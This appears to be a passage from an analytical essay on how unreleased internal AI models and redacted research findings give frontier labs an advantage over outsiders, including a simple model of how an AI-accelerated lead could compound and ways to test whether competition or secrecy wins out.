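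These unreleased models also changed what an observer could conclude about the pace of progress. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi grants that someone who looked only at released models could have seen one jump, at Mythos, and otherwise no change of pace. That explanation fails once the unreleased models are included. He notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Greenblatt may simply have guessed too low, but he also had less information than Anthropic's staff.

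Even after a release, outsiders can't use a model as freely as its maker does. In October, OpenAI's median researcher used agents that would have cost a customer $2,400 a day, or $600,000 over 250 working days. At the 90th percentile, the figures were $23,000 a day and $5.75 million. OpenAI pays only for the computing, but a university group would have to pay something like the full price. Outsiders will therefore find it harder to keep up, and a closed laboratory may lose less by doing without their help.

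### The forecast of a growing advantage for insiders

Shlegeris expects the advantage of working inside a company to shrink as long as competition forces quick releases, but to grow if AI-driven research puts one company safely ahead. He and Anders think that company would release its models later, and that gossip might stop reaching outsiders.

Outsiders may learn less even if releases stay prompt. Companies earn higher margins on finished applications, such as coding tools and research assistants, than on access to the model behind them, and a customer who uses an application can't see exactly what the model is doing. Public pressure or new laws could lead companies to disclose more. California's SB 53 already makes companies report to the state every three months on the risks of models they use internally. Anthropic also published test results for Mythos a month after it began using the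 model, even though it had no plans to release the model at the time. Outsiders can learn something about what a model can do from such disclosures, but they still can't use it for research.

A secret also becomes more valuable when research moves faster. The best open-weight models were about four months behind in early 2026. At Amodei's rate of a fourfold gain a year, a rival whose methods are four months old needs about 1.6 times as much compute to keep up. If the pace doubles, the yearly gain becomes 16-fold and the rival needs

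16^(4/12) ≈ 2.5 times as much.

This is only a rough guide, because METR measured benchmark scores and not the efficiency of training.

Anthropic evidently believes its way of speeding up research is worth hiding. It removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and said the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, wrote that publishing the details could give others a "roadmap" for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the cuts make it harder for others to check METR's work. If METR and Anthropic have misread the data, outside researchers are now less likely to notice.

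How far the advantage could grow depends on whether faster research feeds on itself. Suppose a laboratory gains a lead of one month, uses its better models to gain another k months, then another k², and so on. Its total lead is

1 + k + k² + … = 1/(1 − k) months

if k is less than 1. With k at 0.5 the lead stops at two months, and with k at 0.9 it stops at ten. If k is 1 or more, the lead keeps growing until something else, such as a shortage of compute, slows the laboratory down. METR saw no sign of an important obstacle in the next twelve months, but its view of the possible obstacles changed several times during the study and it has little confidence in the conclusion. Anthropic also redacted the analysis of those obstacles, according to thezvi.

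Competition, however, may keep forcing companies to release their models. They need customers to pay for their chips, and may lose them to a competitor with a nearly equal model if they hold back their best one. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra less than three months after GPT-6 Astra. The oldest of Anthropic's three unreleased models had finished training three or four months before METR's report, whereas OpenAI held back GPT-4 for seven months. But Anthropic's model was still unreleased when METR published, and safety testing or the cost of running the model could explain the delay as well as secrecy could.

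If Shlegeris is right about the later stage, the time between the end of training and release should lengthen, especially at the leading company. Internal models should outperform released ones by a growing margin on the same tests, and outsiders will probably keep underestimating the pace of research, as Greenblatt did. A company might also stop selling the models that are best at research while still selling weaker ones.

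If competition is the stronger force, companies should keep releasing models within a few months of training them, even as AI takes over more of the research. Rivals should also match each new model about as quickly as before. A test of this has to measure the lag in progress as well as in months, because if research moves twice as fast, a four-month lag represents as much progress as an eight-month lag did before.
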